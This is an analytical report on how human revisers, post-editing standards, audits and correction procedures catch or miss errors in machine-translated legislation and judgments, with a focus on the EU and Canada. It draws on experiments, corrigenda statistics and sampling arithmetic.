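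Only the Commission's test measured how many errors a tool found in binding law. A tool that finds every wrong term can still miss errors that don't involve terminology, such as *peut révoquer* ("may revoke").

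## What human revisers catch and miss

Software can point to suspect passages, but a person normally decides whether a translation is good enough to publish or enact. The errors that person can find depend mainly on whether they also read the source text.

### Four kinds of human review

In light post-editing, a translator corrects only what makes the machine's output misleading or hard to understand, and leaves clumsy wording alone. In full post-editing, the translator makes the text as good as a professional translation.

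A second person can then revise the translation, and a proofreader or subject expert may also read it without the source text. For *APEX-VW* (2026), a collection of translated healthcare texts, two linguists edited machine output to publishable quality, and a third proofread the results and checked that the terms were consistent.

| Kind of review | Who does it | What they read | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
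| Light post-editing | A translator | Machine output and source | Internal text that people read for its general meaning |
| Full post-editing | A translator | Machine output and source | Published text |
| Revision | A second qualified person | Finished translation and source | Binding text |
| Reading the translation alone | A proofreader or subject expert | Translation only | A last check for style and absurdities |

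Someone who reads only the translation can't reliably find a fluent error. Suppose one English statute says the Minister "shall revoke" a licence, another says the Minister "may revoke" it, and a system translates both as *peut révoquer*. The translation is wrong only in the first statute, and a reader can't tell that from the French alone.

*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) seems to contradict this. Four professional translators marked errors in Portuguese translations of English travel reviews and eBay help pages, first without the source and a week later with it. The researchers judged that a reader could detect 325 of the 333 reported errors, or 98%, from the Portuguese alone. For example, one system called the Great Wall of China an interior wall.

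Readers can detect that kind of error because they know what the Great Wall is. They can't use general knowledge to tell whether a new statute's deadline should be ten days or thirty, since either could be sensible. The 98% also excludes any error that none of the translators noticed, and the translators differed widely in how many errors they marked. Reading one set of translations without the source, one marked six and another marked 46.

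Readers can also misunderstand a faulty translation without realizing it. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) gave translation students ChatGPT's translations of earthquake instructions without the English. One instruction warned people against sheltering in most doorways, but the Spanish used *puerta*, which usually means the door itself. Only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood it. Most of the others thought it told them not to open a door or not to go through one, and few said they were unsure. The researchers had chosen phrases that looked faulty, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text.

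### What the ISO standards require

Translation companies often promise to follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 17100, from 2015, requires translators to check their own work and a second person to revise it against the source. A subject expert reads the translation, without the source, only if the client asks for this. The standard also sets minimum qualifications, such as a degree in translation. It doesn't cover machine output that a person post-edits.

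ISO 18587 (2017) covers full post-editing of machine translation. The post-editor has to compare the output with the source and needs much the same qualifications as a translator under ISO 17100. The standard doesn't require a second person to revise the result, so a company could comply even if only one person had compared the two texts.

Both standards describe how to provide a translation service, and they apply in the same way to a product manual and a statute. Compliance doesn't establish that two versions have the same legal effect, or that a lawyer has read either of them. A legislature that hires a company under ISO 18587 would need to add independent revision and a legal check to the contract.

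In an October 2024 notice on AI, OTTIAQ, Quebec's professional order for translators, terminologists and interpreters, told members who use AI tools to include at least one quality check by a professional in every case. OTTIAQ considers this the only way for them to meet their professional responsibility. The notice doesn't require a second person to do the check.

### Post-editing compared with translation from scratch

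Several experiments suggest that post-editing legal text saves time without lowering average quality. The most relevant recent one is reported in *Machine translation for language access in government settings* (2026), by Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo. Twenty-seven professional translators translated government legal documents from English into Spanish, post-edited machine output and evaluated quality. Post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch, and overall quality was similar. Raw output from GPT-4 scored higher than output from DeepL or Google Translate.

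In an older experiment, reported in *Post-editing vs. translating in the legal context* (Killman and Rodríguez-Castro, 2022), 26 translators translated English legal passages into Spanish with and without a draft from Google Translate. The drafts came from a pre-neural version, which was much weaker than current systems. The post-edited translations were still significantly better than those done without a draft, and the translators finished them sooner. Most of the translators found the drafts helpful, particularly for terms and set phrases.

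Killman and Rodríguez-Castro also review studies of translators at the European Commission. Post-editing was faster on average in the French, Finnish and Polish departments, although individual translators in the Polish department varied. In a study of the Dutch department, translators mostly changed the register, style or syntax of eTranslation's output. A count of these changes can't show whether the output had few errors of meaning or the translators noticed awkward wording more easily than mistranslated rules.

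Post-editors can also add errors. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026) had 20 students edit ChatGPT's Spanish translation of a German text on inflation. They sorted 132 marked passages by whether ChatGPT or a student had introduced the error, and terminology was the riskiest category. Professionals would probably introduce fewer errors than students, but a reviser still needs to check the edited text as well as the machine's draft.

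These results are good evidence that post-editing is a reasonable way to produce legal translations. They are weaker evidence about whether revisers catch errors that change a legal rule, because average scores can be high even when such errors remain. A better test is to plant errors in a translation and check whether revisers find them.

### How many serious errors post-editors fix

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested how professional translators revise machine translations, though not of legal text. In the main task, 24 freelancers post-edited English medical abstracts and social media posts that the neural model NLLB had translated into Italian or Dutch. Almost all had more than two years of experience and regularly post-edited. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the translations, such as a deleted negation, swapped numbers and wrong acronyms.

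Translators who worked without automatic help fixed only 44% of the planted errors. Three of six restored the deleted negation, and one of six corrected the swapped numbers. All of them had the English source beside the translation, so full post-editing by a professional doesn't guarantee a faithful text.

The system's natural errors were also hard to remove. Other translators annotated a sample of 148 segments before and after editing. In Italian, editors without automatic help reduced major errors from 55 to an average of 19. In Dutch, the number fell only from 39 to 24. The Italian editors cut serious readability problems from 17 to five, but serious mistranslations only from 21 to ten.

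These rates may not apply to law. Legal revisers might check numbers and negations more carefully than someone editing a social media post, and a court's jurilinguist has tools that the experiment's plain editing screen lacked, such as a glossary and translation memory. But legal sentences are often longer than these texts, and some errors in a statute are harder to see than a wrong number.

### Whether highlighting suspect words helps

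Sarti and colleagues also tested three kinds of highlights that showed some editors which words might be wrong. The first marked the words that at least two of three other professional translators had changed. The second was based on the translation system's own uncertainty about each word, and the third on the automatic metric xCOMET. For some of the planted errors, the table shows how many of the six editors in each column fixed each one.

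| Planted error | No highlights | Human highlights | Uncertainty highlights | xCOMET highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 errors | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Swapped numbers | 17% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Reversed meaning of a verb | 67% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Deleted negation | 50% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Highlights helped editors catch more errors overall but didn't help them catch the deleted negation. The uncertainty and xCOMET highlights both marked that error in Italian and Dutch, yet at most half of the editors who saw them fixed it. A highlight shows where to look but not what is wrong, so an editor can check the words that are there and still overlook the missing one.

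The results for natural errors were less encouraging. Italian editors with uncertainty highlights left an average of 42 major errors in the sample, those with xCOMET highlights left 28, and those with no highlights left 19. Dutch editors with uncertainty highlights left the fewest errors, 18, while those with human highlights left more than those with no highlights. Each figure comes from only three translators, so individual differences could explain much of the variation. Highlights didn't consistently save time either.

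When software highlights possible errors in a translation, revisers may stop checking the rest of the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a form of automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated output. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag.

The evidence from translation is mixed so far. Researchers planted an addition that xCOMET didn't flag in either language. Every editor working without highlights removed it, but only half of those with xCOMET highlights did, which fits the theory. xCOMET also failed to flag two wrong acronyms, yet editors with its highlights corrected both more often than those without, perhaps because the other highlights made them more careful.

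*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested unflagged errors more directly. Professional translators marked errors in German translations, some of them with suggestions from a GPT-4 tool. The researchers inserted errors and kept the tool from marking them. Translators with the tool found 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for those without it. However, the inserted errors were often nonsense, such as a mention of squirrels in a sentence about a meeting, and an unflagged *peut révoquer* would be much harder to notice.

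A legislature could therefore give its revisers highlights, but should still require them to compare every sentence with the source. Some of Sarti's translators did this without being told to, because they had stopped relying on the highlights after these missed errors.

### Why people miss errors

Somssich's worry that a translator may never look beyond the machine's term is an example of anchoring, a common explanation for missed errors. *Post-editese* (2019) explains that a draft primes translators, so their translation keeps traces of the system that produced the draft. In *StalePO* (2026), a study of about 24,000 English segments with post-edited Hindi translations, the edited text was closer to the NMT draft 2.3 times as often as it was closer to another system's translation.

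This shows that post-editors keep much of the draft, but they are supposed to, because rewriting correct sentences would waste time. Anchoring causes harm only when the retained wording is wrong, and neither study measured whether it was.

Revisers' expectations may also affect how closely they check a text. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), reviewers checked translations that other people had post-edited, along with unedited output from one strong system. They changed the unedited output less than some of the post-edited texts. The reviewers may have checked less closely because they expected finished translations, or the system may have made few errors.

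Another suspected cause is that revisers come to trust the machine after a long run of correct sentences and read less carefully. The experiments provide little support for this. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had assigned to tables of emissions data. The system's accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how they handled the next seven. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan also found that their annotators changed about as many of the tool's suggestions at the end of the task as at the beginning.

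Those tasks were short and contained fairly frequent errors. A reviser might work on a statute for days and find one serious error in several hundred sections. None of the experiments reproduced those conditions, so the theory may still be right for the texts that matter most.

*Bias in the Loop* found that people with more negative attitudes to AI missed fewer of its mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that were already correct. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a statute, because a second person can restore a correct phrase more easily than find an error that everyone has accepted.

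Fatigue and time pressure are also plausible causes, but none of these studies varied the deadline or the length of the working day. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relation between translators' speed and how much they improved the text. But those translators chose their own pace, so the finding may not apply to a careful translator who has to work twice as fast as usual.

Most of the evidence on working conditions comes from translators' own accounts. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports interviews with 19 professionals, several of whom worried that machine translation and LLMs interfere with the way they verify a text. The Canadian union's complaint about deadlines is similar evidence. Translators can notice problems that a short experiment would miss, but they don't always know what affects their work. Most of the translators in Sarti's experiment said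 that highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, even though those with highlights fixed more of the planted errors.

### What a legal reviser has to know

A reviser of binding law needs to read both languages very well and understand the subject and the legal systems involved. Suppose an English statute says, "The court may award costs to the applicant," and the French version has *des coûts*. A bilingual person without legal training might accept this, because *coûts* is the everyday word for costs. A Canadian lawyer would expect *les dépens*, the legal expenses that one party to a lawsuit must pay the other.

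There is some evidence that subject knowledge improves post-editing. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared 16 experts in language technology with a group of four translators, linguists and translation students. Both groups edited French machine translations of research abstracts in the experts' field, and the experts' versions scored better on average. But the researchers had encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers, whose intended meaning the experts already knew. The groups were also small and uneven.

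General experience may matter less than people assume. Killman and Rodríguez-Castro found no clear effect of years of experience or translation credentials on quality or speed. But they tested 26 people, most of them part-time translators, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Short test passages also don't require the knowledge that a complicated tax bill does.

Few people have all the necessary skills. Ann Marie Boulanger, the legal translator who wrote the Our Languages post, describes a "severe shortage" of qualified legal translators in Canada and says the work takes years to learn. She gives no figures, but Karine McLaren made the same observation about the courts.

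AI could make the shortage worse in the long run. Junior translators have traditionally learned by translating easier passages and having a senior colleague correct them. If a machine drafts those passages, beginners may start out post-editing its output before they have learned to translate. Boulanger warns that less experienced translators may trust machine output too readily. These translators will eventually have to revise difficult laws, and it could take years for anyone to notice that they had learned less.

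Boulanger also makes the opposite argument. Legal documents contain many repetitive passages, and if software drafts them, experts can spend more time on the difficult ones. Suppose a translator has 40 hours for a bill and needs 25 for its routine sections, leaving 15 for the difficult ones, where mistakes are most likely. If post-editing cuts the routine work to 15 hours, she has 25 for the difficult sections. But if her employer then shortens the schedule to 30 hours, she has only 15 for them, as before.

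The two arguments are compatible because one concerns today's experts and the other their successors. An employer could use machine drafts for most work and still have trainees translate some provisions from scratch.

### Designs for human oversight

The most obvious improvement is to add a second reviser. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with professional translators who marked errors in news translations. Some rechecked their own marks, and others checked a colleague's. The table shows how many errors they added or deleted, as a share of the errors already marked.

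| Who checked the marks | Chinese–English: added | Chinese–English: deleted | English–German: added | English–German: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 30% | 11% | 41% | 10% |
| Another translator | 59% | 25% | 55% | 21% |

On the second check, a different person found more new errors than the original translator did, although the original translator's second look was also useful. Some of the added errors may be differences of opinion, but agreement between separate groups of translators rose after the second check, which suggests that it improved the results.

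The second translators also trusted some marks that they should have rejected. Riley and colleagues added false error marks to correct words, and on average the translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One translator kept 79%. A second reviser who sees the first one's corrections may be influenced in the same way, so starting from a clean copy is safer.

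Two independent revisers will miss more errors than a simple calculation suggests, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a translated code contains 50 serious errors and each reviser finds 60% of them. If their misses were unrelated, eight errors would remain after both had finished. But if each reviser finds 90% of 25 easy errors and 30% of 25 hard ones, each still finds 60% overall, yet together they leave about 12, nearly all of them hard.

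Blind retranslation is another way to look for the hard errors. A translator translates selected clauses from the English without seeing the machine's French, so the machine's wording can't influence them. A lawyer then compares the two French versions. If the machine wrote that a deadline runs from *la date de l'avis* and the translator wrote *la réception de l'avis*, the lawyer would see the difference at once.

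Someone has to choose the clauses from the English text, because a clause that the machine left out won't be in the French. The choice should favour duties, penalties, deadlines and exceptions. The method produces false alarms, since two good translators rarely write the same sentence, and it misses the error if the translator and the machine misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way.

LLMs could supply additional translations cheaply. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared LLM translations of Buddhist texts in Pali with several reference translations and looked for the LLM translations whose meaning differed most. These outliers were a good place to start a review, but experts still had to decide which ones were wrong. The important errors included omissions, lost negations and confusion about who did what.

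A third possibility is for the drafter of the English version to read the French. The drafter knows what the provision is supposed to do, which a reviser can only infer from the text. In the pest control example, the person who had just written "crops or livestock" would probably notice that the French mentioned only crops. Experts who edited their own papers got good results, which also suggests the method may work, although none of these studies tested it on legislation.

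Drafters' knowledge of what a bill is meant to say can also mislead them. A drafter who is certain that the Minister must act might read *peut* ("may") as imposing a duty, particularly if French is the drafter's second language. Drafters are also busy when a bill is nearly finished, so they may be most useful for answering a reviser's questions and reading the few clauses where a mistake would do the most harm.

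If staff are scarce, a legislature could have one reviser compare the whole bill with its source and use blind retranslation for the most important clauses. A trainee could do the retranslation and then go through the differences with a lawyer. This would provide an independent check on the bill and give the trainee practice in translating law without a machine's draft.

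## Auditing translations and correcting errors after publication

A reviser can correct the errors in a single bill, but a legislature needs an audit to find out how often its translations go wrong. The audit checks the whole process that produces translations, including the software, the glossary and the revisers.

### The records an audit needs

Suppose a court notices, two years after enactment, that the French version of a statute has *peut révoquer* ("may revoke") where the English has "shall revoke". An auditor has to look beyond the published text to find out how the error got there, because a faulty glossary and a careless late edit need different remedies.

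| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the source text | The English still had "may" on the day of the translation |
| The translation system, its version and its instructions | Other statutes from the same system may contain the same error |
| The glossary and translation memory at that date | An earlier act supplied the wrong phrase |
| The unedited machine output | The machine wrote *révoque*, and a person changed it |
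| Each human change, with its author and date | A reviser fixed the clause, and someone later undid the correction |
| The name of the person who approved the text | Someone can explain whether anyone compared the clause with the English |

Developers update their models often, so the name of an LLM without its version may not identify what produced the text.

The United Nations corrects translations in a way that makes auditing them nearly impossible. Prieto Ramos (2020), in *Facing Translation Errors at International Organizations*, explains that the organization treats a translation error as a "technical reason" for reissuing a document. The new version replaces the old one, with a footnote that gives the date but not the change. The French version of a 2005 report omitted the "not" from "They are not marked", and Prieto Ramos could show this only by finding a copy of the withdrawn text.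 Reissues in French, Spanish or both rose from 30 in 2005 to 155 in 2015, and an outsider can't tell how many corrected translations.

### How little a clean sample proves

Few auditors have time to compare 10,000 segments with their source, so they check a random sample. If a share *p* of all segments contains a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen segments contain none is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

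If a body of law has serious errors in 100 of its 10,000 segments, a random sample of 300 segments will contain none of them about one time in 20 (0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 0.049). An auditor who finds no serious errors in 300 segments can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%. If she finds one, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 160 of the 10,000 segments.

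That calculation assumes that the checkers notice every serious error in the sample. The translators in Sarti and colleagues' experiment fixed only 44% of the planted errors when they worked without highlights. If auditors did no better, finding no serious errors in a sample of 300 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3%, or around 230 errors. An auditor can estimate what share of errors the checkers miss by planting a few known errors in the sample and counting how many of those they find.

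Sampling is also the wrong way to check the provisions that matter most. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 segments create offences, set penalties or fix deadlines for appeals. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If one of the 200 mistranslated a ten-day deadline as thirty days, the sample would have a 3% chance of including it. If the sample missed it, the wrong deadline would stay in force even if the estimate of the average error rate was correct.

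A legislature should therefore have people check all 200 segments and only a sample of the remaining 9,800. At five minutes per segment, checking the 200 would take about 17 hours, and checking a sample of 300 from the rest would take another 25.

### What corrigenda reveal about past failures

Without published audits, researchers have studied corrigenda, the European Union's published corrections. In *Corrigenda of EU Legislative Acts as an Indicator of Quality Assurance Failures*, Biel and Pytel (2021) examined the Polish versions of regulations adopted jointly by the European Parliament and the Council. They found 10 corrigenda from 2004–2006, around the time Poland joined, and 82 from 2015–2017. Of the later corrigenda, 37 corrected only translation errors, 32 corrected only mistakes in the English text that the Polish had reproduced, and 13 corrected both.

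Biel and Pytel also divided the number of corrigenda each year by the number of regulations from that year and the two before it. Excluding purely English errors, the rate was 6.6% in 2015, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.8% in 2017. The 2016 corrigenda mainly concerned more than 600 pages of regulations that the Union had published on a single day in December 2013. Spelling and punctuation accounted for 31% of the corrections in 2016, compared with 6% in 2017, so haste is a likely cause.

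Terminology errors were the largest category of corrections in both periods, at 45% in 2004–2006 and 53% in 2017. Some of these errors changed the scope of a rule. In an aviation security regulation, the Polish term for "unauthorised interference" originally meant "unlawful interference", which covers only intentional acts. The corrected term also covers accidental interference. Other corrections, such as replacing one Polish adjective for "agricultural" with another, had no obvious legal effect.

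Prieto Ramos found a similar increase in French and Spanish, so being new to the Union can't explain all of it. Translation errors led to 42 EU corrigenda in those two languages in 2005 and 150 in 2015. In one directive, the Spanish version of "organised on a for-profit basis" described a body that did not seek profit.

He also scored 388 corrections from the EU, the United Nations and the World Trade Organization by their effect on meaning, from 0 (none) to 2 (serious). Wrong figures averaged 1.71 and wrong references 1.70, compared with 1.30 for wrong terms. Rule-based checks for numbers and references are therefore worth running, even though they are much simpler than an LLM's analysis of a clause.

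These counts include only errors that someone reported, so they don't measure how many errors the law contains. Biel and Pytel think that part of the increase came from national authorities learning that they could ask for corrections. More corrigenda could therefore mean worse translation or better detection. Their study, which they describe as exploratory, covers one language and two three-year periods.

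### Whether machine translation has changed the number

Both studies end before or just as eTranslation arrived in 2017, and Prieto Ramos wrote in 2020 that researchers had not yet examined the effect of the new technology. *Correction of Errors in Legal Acts of the European Union* (Baryń and Kowalski, 2024) gives counts from before and after 2017. A correcting act is a new legal act that fixes an earlier one.

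| Year | Corrigenda in English | Corrigenda in French | Corrigenda in Polish | Correcting acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 74 | 101 | 125 | 11 |
| 2014 | 112 | 175 | 161 | 19 |
| 2018 | 103 | 119 | 139 | 27 |
| 2022 | 137 | 174 | 166 | 73 |

The number of French corrigenda was almost the same in 2022 as in 2014. Most mistakes in an English draft should produce a corrigendum in English too, so the difference between the French and English totals roughly shows how many corrigenda concerned translation alone. That difference fell from 63 in 2014 to 37 in 2022, and the difference between the Polish and English totals fell from 49 to 29. If neural translation had added many new errors to EU law, both differences would probably have grown.

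Corrigendum counts alone are not enough to credit machine translation with reducing errors. Correcting acts nearly tripled between 2018 and 2022, and some of them fix translation errors that a count of corrigenda would miss. The volume of legislation also varies from year to year. Errors surface slowly. Of the 131 Polish corrigenda that Biel and Pytel counted for 2017, only 48 corrected acts from that year. Mistakes that entered the law after the Commission upgraded eTranslation in 2025 may not appear in the figures until the 2030s.

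In *Hybrid AI Framework for Legal Analysis of the EU Legislation Corrigenda*, Palmirani, Sovrano and colleagues used software to sort 2,513 corrigenda and found a concentration between 2004 and 2009. They used only the English versions, so their results mostly concern errors in drafting and publishing rather than translation.

The Commission's Slovene translators came closer to auditing machine translation itself. They began using neural output in 2018, and Arnejšek and Unk (2020) describe an assessment the following year that combined two user surveys, an analysis of reported errors and a later examination of a sample. The assessment covered eTranslation's output but didn't measure the errors left in published law.

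None of these studies isolates the effect of machine translation. To do that, a researcher would need to know which published sentences began as machine output and which a person translated from scratch, then compare how often each kind needed correction in similar texts of the same age. An institution that kept the audit records described above could say how each sentence was first translated, but a corrigendum gives only the wrong words and the right ones.

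### Correcting European Union law

For its own acts, the Commission separates obvious errors from errors of substance. Its Secretary-General can correct an obvious mistake in the original, such as a misspelling or an arithmetical slip. Since 2008 the translation department has been able to correct a mistranslation by corrigendum if three conditions hold:

1. The error is only in a translation.
2. It is easy to recognize, or a comparison with the original shows beyond doubt that it is serious.
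3. It doesn't affect the substance of the text as a whole.

The Commission gives an example of an error that fails the third condition: a decision stating that government aid to a company "is" authorised when the original has "is not". A wrong key term repeated throughout an act also fails it. In such cases the Commission has to adopt a correcting act by much the same procedure as the original act. Baryń and Kowalski counted 73 correcting acts in 2022, all from the Commission.

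The Parliament and the Council usually issue a corrigendum even when the error affects the substance. Lawyer-linguists at the Council prepare it, and a parliamentary committee examines it. Parliament then approves it without a vote unless a political group or 35 members ask for one within 24 hours. In 2022, the Council gave member states only eight days to comment on a correction to the Polish version of a nine-year-old regulation (Council of the EU, *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, 2022).

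The choice between a corrigendum and a correcting act matters to people who relied on the faulty text. A corrigendum replaces the wrong words retroactively, as a treaty correction normally does, whereas a correcting act normally applies only for the future.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, originally required an organization to appoint a data protection officer if its core activities involved large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, "and" data on criminal convictions. A private clinic with thousands of health records and no criminal ones could conclude that this condition didn't apply to it. A corrigendum changed "and" to "or" in May 2018, two days before the regulation began to apply. The English text had the same mistake, so this wasn't simply a translation error, but mistranslating "or" as "and" would have had the same effect. If the corrigendum had come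 two years later, the clinic would have been in breach from the day the regulation began to apply, even though the published text hadn't contained the corrected rule.

Michal Bobek, before he became an Advocate General, argued that a corrigendum that changes the meaning of a law is really an amendment, and should apply only to the future and respect rights people have already acquired. Baryń and Kowalski likewise recommend that the Parliament and the Council use correcting acts for substantive errors. These acts are slow because they have to go through the legislative procedure, and the faulty text stays in force in the meantime.

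On balance, their recommendation seems right for errors that made the law look more lenient than it was, because a correcting act can protect people who complied with the old wording. When the Commission corrected and amended its rules on food-contact plastics in 2020, it let companies that had followed the earlier text keep selling their products for a time. A retroactive corrigendum does less harm when it removes a burden. For example, a 2023 corrigendum deleted "and labelled" from the conditions for selling off existing stocks of wine, which helped producers who had made their wine in time but not yet labelled it.

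Corrections can be faulty too. One corrigendum that Biel and Pytel studied fixed a mistranslated term in only one of the ten places where it occurred. Palmirani and colleagues found that about 81% of the corrections they measured replaced more text than the error required, which makes the actual change hard to spot and could introduce new mistakes. Some corrections come very late, as with the Dutch word for a chain in the rules on calves. Van der Jeught proposes a "red flag" procedure that would require the institutions to fix a language version within a reasonable time once the Court of Justice has found a divergence.

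How the Court corrects a mistake in its own judgments depends on the legal force of the version containing it. The Court issues a formal rectification order if the mistake is in the authentic language of the case, but it can correct the text of another language version and add a footnote.

### Correcting Canadian law

The Canadian government can fix an error in the consolidated statutes on its website without Parliament's approval, because the enacted text prevails over the consolidation. Under the Legislation Revision and Consolidation Act, officials who prepare a formal revision of the statutes can also correct typographical errors and bring the wording of one language version closer to the other, but they can't change the substance.

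A substantive error needs an amending act. Since 1975 Canada's Department of Justice has run the Miscellaneous Statute Law Amendment Program, which gathers small corrections, including fixes for mismatches between English and French, into occasional bills. A correction qualifies only if it is uncontroversial, doesn't involve spending public money, doesn't harm anyone's rights and doesn't create an offence or extend one to new people.

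These conditions exclude many of the errors that matter most. Restoring "livestock" to the French version of the pest control law would cost public money because the government would have to compensate more farmers. Adding the missing catch-all phrase to the French version of the laundering offence in *Daoust* would have exposed more people to prosecution. Both corrections would need an ordinary bill, which competes for time in Parliament.

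An amendment normally applies only to future events. If Parliament restored "livestock" next year, the farmer who had already lost forty cows would still have to argue his case under the old text, unless Parliament made the change retroactive. This rule is harsh on him, but it also protects people who relied on a narrower version of an offence, because the Charter bars courts from convicting someone of an act that wasn't an offence when they did it.

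To correct a regulation, the body that made it has to amend it. The Standing Joint Committee for the Scrutiny of Regulations, a committee of both houses, reviews regulations after they are adopted and can object to differences between the English and French. This is a useful check on published law, but the committee examines the texts, not the translation process behind them.

The rules for correcting court decisions are less settled. The Federal Courts Rules let a court correct a clerical mistake in an order at any time, which would cover a wrong date. It is less clear whether they cover a translation of a judgment's reasons that renders "must" as *devrait* ("should"), since that mistake is neither clerical nor in the order.

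### Who has to measure errors

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. A tool that translates a finished judgment probably isn't high-risk, because the judge has already decided the case. A tool that translates evidence before the decision is more likely to count, but the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can be exempt from the high-risk rules.

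This classification depends on whether a system helps to decide a case, not on the legal force of its output. A mistake in one of the Court of Justice's authentic translations can change a binding judgment even though the software had no part in the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include translating legislation either.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The delay would not bring more translation tools under the rules.

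Another part of the Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, is more likely to affect courts. An organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A court might therefore have to label raw machine translations of its judgments. It would not have to label translations its lawyers had revised, and even a quick, careless review could be enough for the exemption.

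Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to test and monitor systems that make or support administrative decisions, and to publish an assessment of their impact. Translating a judgment or a bill isn't an administrative decision, so the Directive doesn't apply. The rules that do cover translation are the Treasury Board's notice on GCtranslate and the Federal Court's AI principles. Both rely mainly on professional review, although the Court also promises outside audits of AI-assisted data processing.

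Albanesi (2022), in *Legislative Drafting in Multilingual Legal Orders and Computer-Assisted Translation Tools*, argues that the EU's translation tools are transparent enough for law-making provided that human experts are in charge and verify the output. That condition is necessary, but a legislature can meet it without learning whether the verification works, even if revisers miss half of the serious errors. Revealing such a failure would require a duty to measure how many errors revisers miss, and a duty to publish the results so that people outside the institution could see them.

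The high-risk rules require that people be able to oversee a system, and separately require the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But a court can't tell from the provider's test results how many errors remain in the judgments it has published.

The Commission calculates a correction rate by dividing the number of translations it formally corrected in a year by the number it could have corrected from that year and the previous two. The rate was 0.42% in 2015, and the target for 2020 was below 0.5%. A translation with eighty corrections counts the same as one with a single correction, and errors that nobody has noticed aren't counted. A department could also meet the target by discouraging requests for corrections.

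A yearly random sample of newly published law would include unreported errors too, because it doesn't depend on complaints.
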